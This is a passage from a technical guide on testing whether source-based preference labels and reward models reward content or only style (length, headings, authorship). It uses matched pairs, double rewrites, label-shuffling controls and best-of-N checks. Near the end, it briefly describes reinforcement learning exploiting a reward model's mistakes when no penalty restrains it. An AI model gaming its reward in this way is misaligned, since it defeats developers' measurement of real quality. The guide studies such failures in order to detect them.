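*Personalized RewardBench* includes a check of this kind for a published set of pairs. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, had Gemini 3 Flash write both answers to 2,830 questions. For the chosen answer, the model saw a list of what the particular user wanted. For the rejected answer, the researchers told it to avoid those points. They then trained two style-only classifiers on 80% of the users' pairs and tested them on the rest:

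| Features | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of 150 function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Length, sentence length, punctuation and similar measures | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones. That seems too generous to the benchmark, because the six reward models they used for a later check averaged between 60% and 68% on it, and style alone could account for some of those scores. However, the style classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own pairs.

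A low score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of surface clues either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that a classifier given part of the input can miss simple patterns visible only in the whole. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that predict the labels in RewardBench 2. The search found many involving length and lists, but none of its 95 candidates predicted the labels in the section on following precise instructions. That section may have no such feature, or the search may have been unable to express it.

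A high score doesn't prove that the reward model uses the clue. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their training data contained clues that gave away many answers. But when the researchers changed the correct answer by editing the rest of the input, the models took the edit into account.

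A more direct check is to compare how strongly style correlates with the reward model's choices and with human choices on the same pairs. In *WorldPM* (2025), the correlation was consistently higher for the preference model, which suggests that it relied too much on style. The gap tended to shrink with more training data and larger models.

### Pairs with similar length and formatting

If a style-only classifier does well, the developer can check label agreement on pairs that differ little in style. Yang, Ma and colleagues counted two descriptions as matched if their lengths differed by less than 15% of the longer one's length. A developer could also require similar numbers of headings and list items. Agreement on matched pairs that is near 50%, or far below agreement on all pairs, counts against the labels.

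Here is an invented example. Readers judge 400 random pairs and pick a winner in every one.

| Pairs | Label matches readers | Label agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 304 of 400 | 76% | 72% to 80% |
| Different length or formatting | 212 of 250 | 85% | 80% to 89% |
| Matched length and formatting | 92 of 150 | 61% | 54% to 69% |

The labels carry some information about quality. They match readers on 92 of the 150 matched pairs, and random labels would do at least that well only three or four times in 1,000. But the headline figure of 76% overstates how informative the labels are, because agreement is about 23 points lower on matched pairs than on the others (95% interval roughly 14 to 32).

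Style may have swayed readers' choices in the 250 unmatched pairs. Or the matched pairs may be unusual, because two models may write answers of similar length mostly when the prompt is easy and both handle it well. The stronger model's real advantage would then be smaller on those pairs. Matching can also leave too few pairs to test. In an older version of the emotion dataset, only one of 574 pairs met the length rule.

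The developer in this example shouldn't train on the labels yet. Estimating the 61% figure to within four points would take about 570 matched pairs. Finding matched pairs automatically and having people read only those would cost less than continuing to sample at random. The extra readings would also show whether agreement varies by subject, with a margin of about 14 points at 50 pairs per subject. The developer could then keep source labels for subjects where agreement on matched pairs is high and pay for human or judge labels elsewhere. The 250 unmatched pairs need a different test, one that removes the style difference but keeps the pairs in the sample.

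### Rewriting both answers into one style

A language model rewrites both answers in the same style, for example as plain paragraphs of about the same length, and new readers compare the results. If agreement on the 250 pairs stays near 85%, the stronger model's content was better and the matched pairs gave too low an estimate. If agreement falls towards 61%, the original readers were mostly rewarding style, which is evidence against the labels.

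Rewriting both answers is important. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) describe a film review full of typos that a reward model scored at −7.6. When they asked GPT-4o to change the review so that it no longer started with a vowel, GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

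Reber and colleagues turn this into a method for measuring how a reward model responds to a feature. For an answer that has the feature, let $y'$ be a rewrite without it and $y''$ a rewrite of $y'$ that restores it. The effect is the average of

$$r(x, y'') - r(x, y')$$

For answers that lack the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. Both rewritten versions have been through the rewriter, so its unintended changes tend to cancel when the two are compared. The method works if those changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score is additive. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about 60 dollars. Reber and colleagues found that much of the apparent length bias in leading reward models may come from comparing answers that also differ in other ways.

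Ma and colleagues checked *Personalized RewardBench* by having Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrite every answer with different words and sentence structures but the same meaning. The accuracy of the six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, within the calculated margin of about three points for each accuracy. This is better evidence than the style-only classifiers provide that the reward models weren't relying on particular phrasing.

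The result has two weaknesses. On the original answers, three of the six reward models scored at least five points higher or lower in this check than in the benchmark's main results. These differences were larger than any that paraphrasing made. Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual verdicts change in both directions. If 80 of 1,000 verdicts change from right to wrong and 75 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only half a point, so a developer should count the verdicts that change.

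Paraphrasing also leaves in place most clues to which model wrote an answer. After GPT-4o mini paraphrased the answers in Sun and colleagues' study, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the original model more than 91% of the time. Summarising the answers reduced this to about 58%, but a summary can leave out the detail that made one answer better.

A rewriter may also correct a mistake or introduce one. For prompts with checkable answers, the developer can run the check again and drop any pair in which the result has changed. For other prompts, someone has to compare the rewrites with the originals.

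It may be easier to reduce style differences before generating the pairs. Asking for plain text did little in Sun and colleagues' tests, since the classifier still identified the author of 91.4% of responses. Fine-tuning Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT conversations worked much better, reducing accuracy at telling them apart from 96.5% to 59.8%. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether such training preserves the difference in quality that source labels depend on.

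### Training with other labels on the same answers

The tests so far examine the labels, but a developer also needs to know whether training on those labels helps. The clearest way to find out is to train several times on the same prompts and answers, changing only the labels. The runs can use the source labels, an LLM judge's labels, shuffled labels (a coin toss for each pair) and reversed labels.

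If shuffled or reversed labels work as well as source labels, knowing which model was stronger added nothing. Geng and colleagues found that reversing the labels made a finished Llama assistant slightly worse. If judge labels work clearly better than source labels, the developer can compare the improvement with the cost of judging.

Another useful control tests whether the errors in the source labels follow a pattern. Suppose the judge's labels match readers on 85% of the 400 pairs in the invented example, and the source labels match on 76%. Flipping 13% of the judge's labels at random would lower their match rate to about 76% too. If the source labels still produce a worse reward model than the partly flipped judge labels, their errors are probably more harmful than random ones, perhaps because they correlate with style.

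One run per set of labels is seldom enough. If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.7, so a one-point lead could easily be luck. Averaging five runs for each set reduces that standard deviation to about 0.3.

These controls are expensive, and their results may hold only for one training method and one starting model. The final evaluation can also bring back the original problem. If an LLM judge that favors headings scores the trained assistants, source labels that teach the assistants to use headings will look successful. Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid this problem.

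### Testing the finished reward model

Accuracy on held-out source labels is a poor test of a reward model, because the model can score well by recognising the author of each answer. Tests are more useful when authorship gives no clue to which answer is better, or suggests the wrong one.

One test uses human-labelled answers from model families that supplied no training pairs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that reward models are sensitive to changes in how answers are written. In one experiment, replacing some words at random lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. In another, scores derived from DPO-trained models lost up to 7% accuracy on answers from a different model. Some loss is therefore normal, but a much larger loss than that of a reward model trained on human or judge labels counts against the source labels. This test can miss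 a bias towards headings or length if the unfamiliar models' better answers also have more headings or are longer.

#### Pairs by one author

For *JudgeBench*, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times. They kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. They counted a judge as right only if it didn't contradict itself when the answers swapped places. When GPT-4o judged the 350 pairs, it did only slightly better than guessing. Accuracy near 50% on such pairs is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove the labels are bad, because the errors are subtle and may be especially hard to spot for the model that made them. RM-Bench, which varies style and correctness separately, is a ready-made alternative.

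*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) uses some pairs in which one model wrote both answers and others in which two models wrote one each. A reward model that does well only on pairs from two models may be relying on their styles, although errors may also be easier to spot when a different model wrote them.

#### Weak models' correct answers

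When prompts have known answers, a developer can collect pairs in which the weaker model is right and the stronger one is wrong. In the earlier example, where the two models answer correctly 80% and 60% of the time, only the weaker model is right on 12% of prompts, and only the stronger model is right on 32%. Chen, Wei and colleagues used a similar idea to separate a judge's justified preference for its own answers from its preference for its own mistakes.

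Suppose a reward model picks the correct answer in about 82% of pairs overall, but in 92% when the stronger model wrote it and only 55% when the weaker model did. The overall figure hides a strong preference for the stronger model's answers. If accuracy on the weaker model's correct answers were below 50%, that preference would usually outweigh correctness. Some pairs in which the weaker model's answer is marked correct will be misleading, because a weak model can reach the right answer by luck and a benchmark's answer key can be wrong.

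Arena votes can provide a similar test for prompts without known answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Selecting surprising votes like these also selects mistakes. If careful readers would prefer the longer answer in 65% of such pairs before selecting by vote, and 15% of all votes are mistakes, about a quarter of the votes in the set are wrong. Even a perfect reward model would then score only about 75% on it.

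#### Best-of-N with checkable outcomes

Best-of-N is the closest of these tests to actual use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses 32 answers per prompt from one model and checks each with unit tests or answer matching. The errors occur naturally, so they resemble the ones a reward model has to score in use. The developer can compare how often the reward model picks a correct answer with how often the first answer or the most common one is correct. A reward model fails if it does no better than taking the first answer, and accuracy that falls as N grows also counts against it.

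Accuracy on pairs is a weak substitute for this test. Ma and colleagues used their six reward models for best-of-16 and for reinforcement learning, with a small Qwen model writing the answers and an LLM judge scoring them. Their benchmark's rank correlation with the results was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, although they call it a faithful predictor. With six reward models, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on pairs, about 54%, came second in both.

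Passing a best-of-N test doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will work. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, best-of-16 selection with each of the six reward models raised the small model's average score, but reinforcement learning with two of them lowered it. The researchers had set the penalty for moving away from the original model to zero, which makes it easier for training to exploit a reward model's mistakes. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore try a short run first and check the answers with something other than the reward model.
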